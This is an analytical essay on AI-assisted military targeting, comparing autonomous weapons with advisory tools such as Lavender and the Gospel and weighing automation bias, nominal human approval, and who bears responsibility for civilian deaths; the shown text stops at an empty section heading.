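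The moral gambit classifies a weapon by its purpose, so a drone sent to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it kills someone. Oddly, a drone aimed at a propane tank would also qualify. Only the further requirement that users reduce the risk of deaths as far as possible rules out attacking a gas container in a city.

The third objection was meant to protect civilians, but piloted drones endanger them too. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russia had committed murder, as a crime against humanity, by hunting civilians with drones on the Dnipro's right bank. The attacks killed nearly 150 people in ten months and struck ambulances. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) emphasises that humans continuously controlled every attack. The pilots could see their victims and could have chosen not to attack.

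An opinion piece on a Northern Irish political website is right that human control does not protect civilians from someone who wants to kill them. But a commander who plans such killings with piloted drones needs pilots willing to carry out each one, and any of them may refuse or later testify. With drones that search an area for targets and attack on their own, the commander would need only someone to launch them.

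## Do targeting tools that only advise raise the same objections as autonomous weapons?

Mostly they do, because most of the objections concern a machine's judgement about whom to kill, and software can make that judgement without firing anything. The main exception is the fear that machines will make governments readier to go to war, which applies much more to autonomous weapons than to tools that only advise. Advisory tools also leave a person who can refuse each attack, and much of the disagreement about them is over how effective that safeguard is.

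Formally, a decision-support tool differs from an autonomous weapon because it only makes a recommendation and does not carry out the attack.

### Where each one works

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the targeting cycle into four phases. Autonomous weapons work in only one, while advisory tools can contribute to all four.

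| Phase | What an advisory tool can do | What an autonomous weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Run wargames that influence strategy (more an aspiration than a practice so far) | Nothing |
| Finding and listing targets | Nominate and rank targets, suggest a munition, help estimate civilian harm | Nothing |
| Carrying out the attack | Track a target, signal when he reaches a place, suggest an available weapon | Identifies, selects and attacks the target |
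| Assessing the result | Estimate the damage, help write reports | Nothing |

People decide in advance what kinds of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to the particular targets it finds. With an advisory tool, a person is supposed to decide on each target. Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, fits neither description well. Officers set the score at which a man became a potential target, the software applied that threshold to particular men, and other officers then approved the results.

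An army can also turn an advisory system into an autonomous one, or the reverse. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire at what it has detected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. In some experimental programmes, engineers have connected advisory software to fire controls to cue a weapon automatically for the user. Blanchard and Bruun add that a tool becomes a de facto autonomous weapon if its users passively approve whatever it recommends.

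### Judging and attacking

With target lists, the machine does much of the judging and people carry out the attack, which is the reverse of terminal guidance. An objection that applies to target lists but hardly at all to terminal guidance must therefore be an objection to machines doing the judging.

By this test, the dignity objection is about judgment, because Asaro and Heyns wanted a person to consider each death before causing it. A pilot who marks a truck has at least considered that truck. An officer who hears a man's voice on the phone and approves the strike has confirmed the target's sex, which is no reason to kill him. The officer has still decided that this particular man should die, and nobody makes that decision when a drone hunts for targets over an area. But Heyns wanted someone to weigh the target's life, and an officer can approve a strike without doing so.

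The objection needs a limit, or it would condemn ordinary soldiers, who shoot at enemies in uniform without considering them as individuals. Soldiers can tell from the uniform that the person is a fighter. A man at home with his family wears no uniform, so somebody has to work out from evidence whether he is a fighter, and armies give this work to the software. Wood and colleagues make a similar distinction between advisory tools. They argue that a tool that processes intelligence takes over some of the analysis, while a tool that nominates targets may let people hand over the decision about who lives and dies.

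Reliability also depends mainly on how well a system judges who is a target. A program that mistakes a medic for a fighter makes the same mistake whether it sends his name to an officer or steers a drone towards him. Blanchard and Bruun list weaknesses that both kinds of system share. The software may fail in conditions its developers did not plan for, an enemy may feed it false data, and its errors may fall more heavily on one sex or race. They call the harm from an autonomous weapon direct and the harm from an advisory tool indirect, because a person must first accept the tool's advice and act on it.

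Human review protects people only if reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a program lists 1,000 people as targets and 100 of them are civilians. An autonomous weapon that relied on the program would attack all 100 civilians. If reviewers caught 60 of the errors, the army would attack 40 civilians, and if they caught none, it would attack all 100. Reviewers who see only the data the program used will tend to repeat its mistakes, so they need other evidence. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, notes in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources before analysts may treat something as a potential target.

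Automation bias threatens advisory tools most, because their main safeguard is the user's willingness to disagree. Schmitt thinks too much scepticism can also endanger civilians. He writes that people often trust their own instincts over a machine's conclusions, and that commanders dislike losing control of decisions. Tal Mimran and three colleagues, who also defend such tools, warn in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) that automation bias is hard to avoid when fighting is intense.

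They may be right about different people. A senior commander has the authority and confidence to overrule the software. But a source in the Israeli targeting centre described superiors counting the targets that analysts produce, which gives an analyst a practical reason to accept the software's recommendations even if he doubts them.

Human control over an attack requires the power to stop it and enough knowledge to judge whether to. A pilot whose drone has lost its link knows what he attacked but can no longer call it off, while an officer with a list of suggested targets can stop any strike but may not know enough to see why he should. The remedies therefore differ. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun describe limits on the type of target, the area and the duration, along with switches that let a supervisor intervene. Such a switch would not help the officer, who can already refuse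 a strike. For advisory tools, Blanchard and Bruun say what matters is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the tool's output.

The fear that robots will make war too easy is mostly about attacking. A target list doesn't keep soldiers out of danger, so it doesn't weaken two of the restraints Heyns described, the fear of dying and the fear of losing loved ones. It may weaken the reluctance to kill, since an officer can tell himself that the computer found the target. Lists also remove a practical limit on attacks during a war, because an army cannot attack people it has not identified. A government might go to war more readily if it believed that software would make the war quick and precise, but the prospect of losing no soldiers is a stronger temptation.

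Advisory tools also differ from autonomous weapons in who can be held responsible, because a person always approves the attack. But it may not be fair to blame that person for the software's mistake.

### If a person decides

Some people think advisory tools don't raise the same objections because a person formally makes the decision. They can point out that a person may refuse a name for a reason the software's makers didn't foresee. An officer might recognise the address as a building where his unit has just seen refugees, or remember that an informant described the man as a doctor. An autonomous weapon can hold fire only under conditions its makers built in. If officers approve names too quickly, the army can also order them to slow down the next morning, but it would have to redesign or withdraw a weapon that chose targets badly.

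Lawyers who take this view think existing law is adequate because it already places duties on those who plan and approve attacks. Schmitt finds nothing inherently unlawful in the Gospel or Lavender. He largely follows the Israeli army's account, in which an analyst tests each suggestion from the Gospel against the legal criteria for a military target and a higher-ranking intelligence officer reviews the result. A separate group, which may include planners and legal advisers, then decides whether and how to attack. He therefore considers it misleading to judge the process by a 20-second check, which would be only one step.

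Schmitt also argues that the tools can help armies obey the law. Intelligence that analysts overlook or send to the wrong desk can cause mistaken strikes, and software can put everything known about a building in front of the person assessing it. He suggests that in some circumstances, failing to use such a system might arguably breach the duty to take feasible precautions. He answers the complaint that the tools narrow what analysts see by saying that they remove apparently irrelevant information and leave more time for the rest. This helps only if the information removed really is irrelevant. If the software leaves out the one report showing that a man had quit Hamas, even a careful analyst will be confident that he is still a member.

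Mimran and his colleagues call the Gospel "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", because commanders may ignore its recommendations. They count only two of the Israeli systems they discuss as autonomous weapons, the missile defences Iron Dome and David's Sling. They still question whether algorithms like the Gospel's can be explained, especially when the targets are people, and warn that unexplained outputs may hamper investigations into possible war crimes. They also call for a legal review of such tools.

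Schmitt wrote about the tools "in the abstract" and had no first-hand knowledge of how the Israeli army used them. He described Lavender as a database with no predictive function, but the Unit 8200 colonel's lecture makes that doubtful. An analyst who opens a file containing a high score receives a conclusion along with the evidence. Schmitt found the reports that people accepted the tools' output without checking it especially troubling. His article makes a good case that an army can use such tools lawfully, but most of his critics worry about armies that use them badly.

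### If the person defers

If replacing the reviewing officer with a timer that approves each name after 20 seconds would lead to the same deaths, the officer's decision makes no difference to the people killed, and it is hard to see how it could make all the moral difference between a tool and a weapon. Using the reports about the Israeli army as their case study, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that advisory tools increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can therefore constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the idea that such tools are benign because they only assist people. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly warns that using these tools to speed up targeting encourages people to rely on unverified results.

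Dorsey (2025) applies this concern to proportionality in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* Dorsey argues that no formula can replace a reasonable commander's judgement of the circumstances, because nobody can express the value of destroying a bridge and the loss of a family in the same units. Commanders can still mistake a number on a screen for an answer, and those who rely on such numbers may gradually lose the skill to question them.

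Dorsey traces the habit to wars before AI. In Vietnam, the United States scored villages on enemy presence and government control, using data that were partly subjective and sometimes manipulated. It later set limits on how many civilian deaths a commander could accept before he had to ask a superior. The limits were supposed to send difficult cases up the chain of command, but Dorsey thinks they also gave the impression that any number below the limit was acceptable. She argues that an attacker should weigh proportionality only if some civilian harm remains unavoidable after all feasible precautions. An officer who starts from a permitted number of deaths has less reason to look for ways to avoid them.

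This history also makes it harder to blame the software. Officers were relying on crude numbers long before algorithms ranked targets, and Dorsey herself says the new tools extend an older way of thinking. Schmitt says neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm. Dorsey's argument about proportionality therefore applies less to those two tools than to the separate program that, according to Abraham's sources, calculated how many people were in a house.

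Schmitt and Dorsey largely agree about what the law requires but disagree about whether people will keep exercising the required judgement once a machine has given them an answer. For Gaza, the most useful figure would be the share of Lavender's names that officers rejected, but the army has not published it. A rate near zero would support the comparison with a timer, unless the list was almost perfect. A rate of one in five would show that the officers were doing something a timer could not, but not that they were rejecting the right people.

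### Wider reach, less scrutiny

Advisory tools may be worse than autonomous weapons, because they affect more of a war and fewer rules are written with them in mind. A mistake in a target list can carry through to the attack, because everyone who works on it afterwards assumes the list is right. The person choosing the bomb, for example, doesn't usually check again whether the target is a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on such tools early in the targeting cycle can make it harder to explain later why an army used force.

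The tools can also harm people whom nobody attacks. Software that rates almost everyone in Gaza requires surveillance of almost all of them, while a weapon that hunts tanks doesn't require records of anyone's phone calls. People who know that changing phones may raise their score could become afraid to do ordinary things, even if the army never acts on the score.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states that have joined it to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. This plainly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun say it is less clear whether it covers advisory tools. The Red Cross argues that it does when the tools are built into weapons or influence how armies use weapons. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Mimran and his colleagues think it should carry out some such review anyway. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability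 for AI Generated War Crimes*, criticize UN expert groups for focusing narrowly on outlawing fully autonomous weapons while armies were already using advisory tools.

AI companies may also benefit from the focus on weapons that act without human involvement. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the "red lines" drawn by leading AI companies set a very low bar because they concentrate on such weapons. The same companies help build software that finds and ranks targets. According to the article, the United States credits such tools with generating about 1,000 targets a day in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

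On 28 February 2026, during that campaign, American forces bombed a school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Four and a half months later, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) noted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the US Department of Defense had still issued no official statement. Without one, outsiders cannot establish what part, if any, an advisory tool played. The bombing is therefore weak evidence that such tools kill civilians, but it shows that an army may reveal little about an attack even when people formally approved it.

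Weak regulation of advisory tools is a reason to regulate them, but it does not show that they are more dangerous than autonomous weapons. Advisory tools also create witnesses, an advantage their critics tend to overlook. If Lavender had sent its targets straight to drones, far fewer officers would have known what it got wrong, and perhaps none would have felt guilty enough to tell a journalist.

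### One label for many tools

Wood and colleagues think that much of this argument is badly framed, because "AI" covers many technologies and criticism of one tool may not apply to another. They describe a system sold by the American company Primer that filters, translates and summarises Russian radio conversations. Its most likely faults are linguistic, such as flagging a harmless local expression as suspicious because its developers trained it on the wrong dialects. The face-recognition software that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine could mistake one person for another who looks similar. A third program, GAMECHANGER, helps American defence staff search their own regulations, and hardly anyone would consider it a step towards autonomous weapons.

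Tools that advise on the same attack can push their users in different directions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, an application with optional AI that looks for signs of civilians near a target. The user confirms or rejects each sign before it goes into the assessment of possible harm to civilians. If the user trusts a warning too readily, the army may call off a strike it could lawfully have made, which is a much smaller mistake than killing the wrong man. But if the software finds nobody and the user assumes the building is empty, he may kill everyone inside. This account relies on a company representative's claims, which don't include how often the software misses people.

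Wood and colleagues are right that a judgement about "military AI" as a whole is almost useless. Their categories overlap, though. They concede that a tool that only processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets, and make it just as badly. If Primer's software mistranslated a joke as a threat, and another program used the summary to rate the speaker, the translation would have helped to choose a target. Whether a tool raises the same objections as autonomous weapons therefore depends less on its label than on which questions it answers for users and whether they can still answer those questions themselves.

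### The same man, killed two ways

Suppose a rescue worker changes his phone often and speaks every day to people an army is watching, because he arranges ambulances for them. Software compares his calls with those of known militants and wrongly rates him as a fighter. In one version, the army has loaded such ratings into a drone that circles his district, searches for the phones of men rated as likely fighters, and attacks those men. It finds his phone and kills him. In the other version, his name appears on a list. An officer checks that the voice on the phone is a man's and approves the strike, and a drone of the same type kills him.

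The two deaths are almost the same for the man, because he was a civilian both times and the same mistake killed him. But he had a chance of surviving in the second version, because the officer might have asked what work he did. If officers catch one in five such mistakes, one in five people in his position survives, and that is a real moral advantage of the list. If they check only voices, he had almost no chance. The kind of weapon could matter more to his family than either procedure, because a small charge might kill him alone in the street, while a bomb on his house would kill them too.

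The officer who launched the circling drone accepted a risk to everyone in the district whom the software might misjudge, and he may never learn that the rescue worker existed. The officer who approved the name decided to kill a particular person. He can be asked what he knew about the man, whose voice he may remember, and he could have refused without cancelling the rest of the operation. But an officer can approve a name without considering the person, and the one who launched the drone may have thought harder about the danger if he read the test results and confined the flight to an area where few civilians remained.

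The army would probably handle the two mistakes differently. After the drone attack, investigators would have reason to suspect the weapon, ground it, and test how often it picks the wrong people. After the approved strike, the file would show a proper target and an officer's signature. If the mistake were discovered, the army might discipline the officer and keep using the ratings. Other rescue workers with similar phone records would still be on the list, and the next officer would have no reason to doubt their names.

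## Who is responsible when a person only nominally approves a machine's target?

Responsibility lies mostly with the people who set up the approval process, because they decided how long the reviewer had, what he had to check and how many mistakes the army would accept. The officer who signed usually bears some blame too, though less, and cases where nobody is to blame are rare.

### What responsibility requires

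People normally hold someone responsible for a death if he knew or should have known what his action could lead to, had control over it, and could realistically have refused. All three conditions come in degrees. Ignorance does not excuse someone who could easily have found out, and an officer who would lose his post for refusing has less of a chance to refuse than one whose superiors welcome questions.

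A person can be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. A surgeon has to account for a patient's death even if she made no mistake. The philosopher Seumas Miller also separates moral responsibility from causing something and from the duties that come with a job in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025). A volcano or a program can cause deaths, but only people can be morally responsible for them.

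### Three officers and one wrong name

Suppose software wrongly lists a civilian as a fighter, and three officers, each working under different conditions, all approve a strike on him.

Suppose an officer has two hours to review a name suggested by software, and has evidence that the software did not use, such as an informant's report or recent drone footage. If the evidence showed that the person was a civilian and the officer overlooked it, he is to blame. If the informant lied convincingly, the officer is still responsible for the decision but hardly to blame. He would be in the same position if a colleague, rather than the software, had suggested the name.

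One of Abraham's sources described a routine in which an officer has 20 seconds to review a target and checks only that the voice on the phone is a man's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. On either account, the commanders set the standard for approving targets.

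An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target cannot know that a particular approval is a mistake, but he knows that he has little information about it. Suppose he approves 40 names a day and has heard that one in ten is wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent, so he can be almost certain of approving at least one civilian on any given day.

His lack of time may also be a weaker excuse than it sounds, since 40 checks of 20 seconds take less than 14 minutes. He did have to hurry if a target might leave home at any moment or if other work filled his day. Otherwise he had time to look longer, but lacked evidence or an order to look for it.

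The last officer has good information, but his superiors expect 50 approved names a day. How far this excuses him depends on how many names he receives. If the software sends him 70, about seven are wrong, and he can reject them all and still meet the quota. If it sends him exactly 50, he misses the quota whenever he rejects one. He could still refuse. If he would only be reprimanded for it, he has little excuse for killing an innocent man, though he has more if he would go to prison.

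### Blaming the officer who signs

The case for blaming the approver is that he was the last person who could have prevented the death. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence department institute, Lukas Filler writes that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. Miller likewise holds that operators freely choose to pull the trigger and should not do so if the attack would be unlawful.

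In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson gives an example in which holding the person who approves the targets responsible is clearly unfair. A ship's gun has to hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds, and fires only while a sailor holds down a button. She formally approves every shot, but nobody could judge 1,000 targets in that time. Simpson says that holding her liable for a mistake would be "exploitative" and would let the navy avoid responsibility as an organisation.

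The officer checking voices has 4,000 times as long for each target as the sailor has, but his task is much harder because a drone flying at a warship is almost certainly hostile, while a man answering his phone could be anyone.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She argued that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises her idea of a *moral crumple zone* as one that protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

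An army would be using its reviewers this way if it disciplined the officer who signed and changed nothing else. Elish's idea helps predict who will be blamed, but not who deserves it. The officer who had two hours and ignored clear evidence is also the nearest human, but punishing him would be fair.

### Blaming those who set the procedure

The commander who set the procedure usually meets all three conditions for responsibility better than the approver does. If Abraham's sources are right, whoever let Israeli officers approve Lavender's targets without checking the intelligence behind them knew the system's error rate, controlled the rule, and could have chosen a different one. Filler compares such commanders with the captain of an American warship, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. He thinks a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable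 should not delegate lethal action to it.

Simpson moves responsibility further up, from commanders in the field towards the institutions that approve and regulate the software. His example is a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that experts first took for a blunder. By the program's own estimate, the chance of a human playing it was one in 10,000. Simpson expects military software to recommend equally strange plans, some of them brilliant. A commander cannot judge such a plan on its merits, because it contradicts what she has learned about fighting. She can rely only on the software's general reliability, which the people who tested it have to establish. In Simpson's view, she is not to blame if she uses the software as instructed and the plan fails.

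He extends this to unsurprising recommendations, and compares the commander to a doctor whose software diagnoses better than she does. The doctor's job would be to make sure the software suits the case and then follow it.

The comparison works less well for target lists. An officer can look for other evidence that a man is a fighter without understanding why the software chose him. Hospitals also learn whether their patients recover, while Abraham's sources said the army had stopped its usual post-strike checks when the targets were junior militants. Officers have no good reason to defer to software if their institution does not find out how often it is wrong. "Used as instructed" is also a weak defence if the instruction was to skip the evidence, since an officer can see what is wrong with that without understanding algorithms.

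Political leaders know less about the procedure but decide what the army is trying to achieve. Miller holds politicians responsible for approving an unpredictable weapon if they knew, or should have known, that it could cause great loss of life. By the same reasoning, ministers who demand thousands of targets quickly should ask how anyone will check them.

Designers are responsible for faults they could foresee. The developers who reportedly used civil defence workers as examples of militants chose those examples. A company whose product the army adapts has much less control. +972's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (April 2024) describes the army's use of Google's photo software to identify people in Gaza. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who campaigns against the company's Israeli contracts, objected that the software had learned from family photographs.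 The engineers who built it for families could hardly have known the army would use it this way, but Google's managers could not claim ignorance after the New York Times reported it.

### Can so many people share the blame?

When many people are involved, each can blame the others. In the polemical paper *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) argues that designers, engineers, military controllers and politicians each hold part of the responsibility, that none may fully "own" the killing, and that governments use this to evade blame.

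Miller argues that people who act together are jointly responsible. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. They killed him jointly, so none of them can claim to have done only a quarter of the killing. Miller allows that the operator may bear less responsibility than the others. He also sees a case for holding the institution liable for what its members did together.

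Holding participants responsible works best when they know they are taking part in a killing. That includes the analyst who labels training data for a targeting program, but not the engineer whose work helped families find their holiday pictures.

Holding the institution responsible has a practical advantage because an institution, unlike a junior officer, can pay compensation and change the procedure. But an army cannot go to prison, and a general might prefer a finding against "the system" to one against himself. A fair inquiry would need to blame both the institution and the people who ran it.

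### Is it ever nobody?

Miller denies that unpredictable machines create a gap in moral responsibility, because someone chose to use them knowing they were unpredictable. Filler similarly argues that any gap in accountability is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He warns that software can become a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see a killing as technically authorised rather than as something they did.

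Simpson accepts a narrower gap, arguing that someone is always responsible but sometimes nobody is to blame. For example, an army might test a system thoroughly, use it where the expected benefits outweigh the risk to innocent people, and still kill a civilian by mistake. He also requires that autonomous weapons put civilians in less danger than an army without them would, and in as little danger as the technology allows.

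Simpson is probably right about this, and Filler's claim is too sweeping if it means somebody must always be at fault. But Simpson's exception does not cover an army that relies on nominal approval, because such an army has not taken the care that would make a mistake blameless.

The gap in criminal law is harder to close. Prosecutors usually have to prove what one person knew or intended, and an officer who approves 40 names knows that some are probably civilians, but not which. Lawyers disagree about whether accepting that risk is enough for a war crime. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects impunity to be the most likely result as weapons become more autonomous, partly because prosecutors will struggle to prove a guilty mind. Miller also accepts that there may be a legal gap, but insists that there is no moral one.

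### Can people help deferring to a machine?

If people cannot help trusting a machine, it is unfair to blame a reviewer for doing so, and careless for a commander to rely on the reviewer's scepticism. The evidence on automation bias suggests that how much people defer to machines depends heavily on who they are and how they work.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario with help from either a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn assumed that the public could stand in for the military, because junior personnel do this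 sort of identification and they saw no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently from civilians.

The study with Samotin tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the experiment. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Switching from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one is a sign of automation bias.

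The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust and relied on the algorithm more appropriately than the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it and that their findings are limited.

Research on civilian tasks also suggests that automation bias depends on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to check the advice.

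These experiments show that well-trained people can resist a machine's advice, but not that officers in Gaza did. Targeting officers are experts doing their own job, but they work under different conditions from the cadets in the West Point survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and in which nobody died if a cadet was wrong. The cadets also formed an opinion before they heard the algorithm's, whereas an officer working through a list starts with the software's conclusion and has no view of his own to defend. If incentives explain much of the bias, an officer whose superiors count approvals should defer more than an online worker, who isn't rewarded for agreeing.

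Better software can weaken human oversight. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program wrongly includes 200 civilians in a list of 1,000 names, and wary reviewers catch half of the errors. If another program wrongly includes only 100, but reviewers trust it completely and catch none, 100 civilians remain on each list.

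Training officers simply to distrust machines would be dangerous too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Is human approval a fiction?

Some critics think human approval is mainly for show. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, calls the human in the loop "nothing more than a convenient fallacy" that lets armies deny that their killing is automated. He argues that the developers of AI targeting never meant it to allow more than routine oversight. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, makes the more careful claim that adding a person at the end of the process creates only the "nominal appearance" of meaningful control. She adds that focusing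 on the final click draws attention away from the people who prepared the data.

If people approve a machine's targets without properly checking them, that is a reason to improve the check. Similarly, a bank whose auditors sign accounts without reading them needs auditors who read them.

A more careful check would sometimes be practical. Giving 20 minutes to each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its reported peak would take about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 analysts at eight hours a day. Twenty minutes may be too short to establish that someone is a fighter, and many analysts would have lacked good evidence to review, but it is 60 times as long as the reported 20-second check.

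An army could also test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It could add the names of known civilians to the target list, after making sure that nobody could attack them, and count how many the officers reject. If the officers approved nearly all of them, the army would know that the review did not work, and its commanders could not later claim that they had trusted it.

Downey's criticism is still fair where an army wants someone to approve targets without scrutinizing them, because better procedures will not help if commanders intend to ignore them. It is also fair where no useful check is possible, as with the sailor and the 1,000 drones. In that case the navy should stop describing her as the person who decides, treat the gun as an autonomous weapon, and hold the people who chose to switch it on responsible.

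### Does routine approval wear away moral skill?

Nominal approval may also harm the people who give it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people develop moral judgement by practising it. On this view, an officer who often has to decide whether someone may be killed learns to notice reasons for sparing that person. If software supplies the answers, the officer gets out of practice, and later recruits may never learn. Philosophers call this *moral deskilling*.

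Güneysu combines Vallor's argument with Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in massacres. In Kelman's account, authority makes people's own judgement seem unnecessary, routine turns the killing into a series of technical tasks, and the victims lose their individual identity. This fits an officer who trusts the program, repeats one check all day and knows each man mainly as a score.

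Moral deskilling would make blame harder to assign. An officer who can no longer see what is wrong with his work may deserve less blame for the targets he approves now, and those who kept him in that job more. He would still be responsible for the targets he approved early on, when he could see what was wrong and carried on.

The military evidence is thin. Güneysu cites Israeli soldiers in Gaza who mocked Palestinians, and footage of soldiers demolishing a building as a birthday present for one soldier's two-year-old daughter. These soldiers may not have been the ones who approved targets, and soldiers have behaved cruelly in many wars without AI. Güneysu also blames the army's technological superiority and its distance from the people it was fighting, and calls for more research on what the software contributed.

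Nigel Biggar, a critic of Vallor's argument, expects soldiers who work with AI to become "differently skilled". Two other critics, Guha and Galliott, call her prediction speculative. Güneysu replies that deskilling is well documented in civilian work such as nursing. That is a good reason to look for it in armies, but it does not show whether an officer's conscience would weaken, or how quickly. Some of the officers who spoke to Abraham felt guilty after months of war, so they had not lost the ability to recognise a wrong. An army could test the claim by giving analysts the same files with and without the software's score, at the beginning and end of a year.

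### Does blaming the algorithm excuse people?

When newspapers reported on Lavender, some experts worried that talk of killer software would let humans escape blame. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 that how armies use such systems is part of what matters, and that "those are human decisions". The technology journalist Brian Merchant said that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already had in mind.

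Saying that software helped to cause a death does not excuse anyone, as long as people keep Miller's distinction between causing something and being responsible for it. Bad brakes can cause a crash, but a mechanic who knew about them is still to blame. Writers sometimes blur this distinction. Radeljić condemns governments for shifting blame onto machines, yet he calls AI a "non-state actor" and an "active participant", which are descriptions a government could use to shift blame.

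The opposite slogan can excuse people too. Merchant also said "the problem isn't with the AI", and a court that took this literally might never question the people who trained and tested the program.

Filler separates traceability, a record of how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. If the record of a strike contains only a name, a score and a signature, every inquiry will end with the officer who signed. To look beyond that officer, investigators would need to know who set the score, who decided that 20 seconds was enough, and which test results those people had read.

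## Is fast, large-scale target generation wrong in itself?

Finding lawful targets quickly is not wrong in itself, but doing it on a large scale creates a problem that careful approval of each target does not solve. An officer who approves a strike decides only whether that one attack is acceptable, not how many attacks are enough. Armies used to face that second question sooner because they ran out of targets.

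The easiest way to judge speed and scale separately from the objections to machines is to assume that reviewers with enough time, evidence and authority examine every target the software suggests and reject the doubtful ones.

### How much faster the lists grew

The usual evidence that target generation has sped up is a comparison by former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi, who said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza but produced 100 a day in 2021. In the same interview, reported in Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he added that the army attacked half of the new targets. According to The Jewish Press (2024), he gave the interview on 30 June 2023, so he was not describing the war that began that October.

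Taken literally, Kochavi's comparison implies a 730-fold increase, which is almost certainly too high. He compared days of intense fighting with whole years, and an army looks harder for targets during a war. While still in office, he said in JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month* that the army could now produce as many targets in a month or two, depending on the arena, as it once had in a year, which is a six- to twelvefold increase.

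Kochavi also credited a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers who used AI, whereas *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) attributes the 100 targets a day to the Gospel alone. A unit of that size could examine 100 targets a day properly. If 100 of its members each spent eight hours a day checking targets, every target would get eight hours. At the rate the army reported for the first five weeks of the 2023 war, about 430 attacks a day, each would get almost two hours. An army can therefore generate targets quickly and still approve them carefully, up to a point.

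### What the Lavender figures add up to

The reported size of Lavender's list is well above that point. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At eight hours each, it takes 296,000 hours, more than a year's work for the same 100 reviewers. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own routine, so the 206 hours is an illustration, not a record of what the army did.

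An error rate of 10 per cent on 37,000 names means that the system wrongly listed 3,700 people, exposing them to the risk of attack. Being listed did not necessarily lead to an attack, and there is no public count of how many of the 37,000 the army bombed.

Even with good review, generating targets on a large scale can put more innocent people at risk. If a system with a 10 per cent error rate generated 37,000 targets and officers caught nine in ten of the 3,700 mistakes, 370 would remain. At the old pace of 50 targets a year, the same error rate with no review would produce five. Review would cut the share of mistakes to 1 per cent in the first case, but 74 times as many innocent people would be at risk.

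Someone who thinks only the share of mistakes matters will reply that the longer list also contains far more real fighters, so the military benefit per mistake is at least as great. This assumes that striking the thousandth fighter helps the attacker as much as striking the first, and that the harm of each strike is independent of the others, but neither assumption is obviously true.

### When targets were scarce

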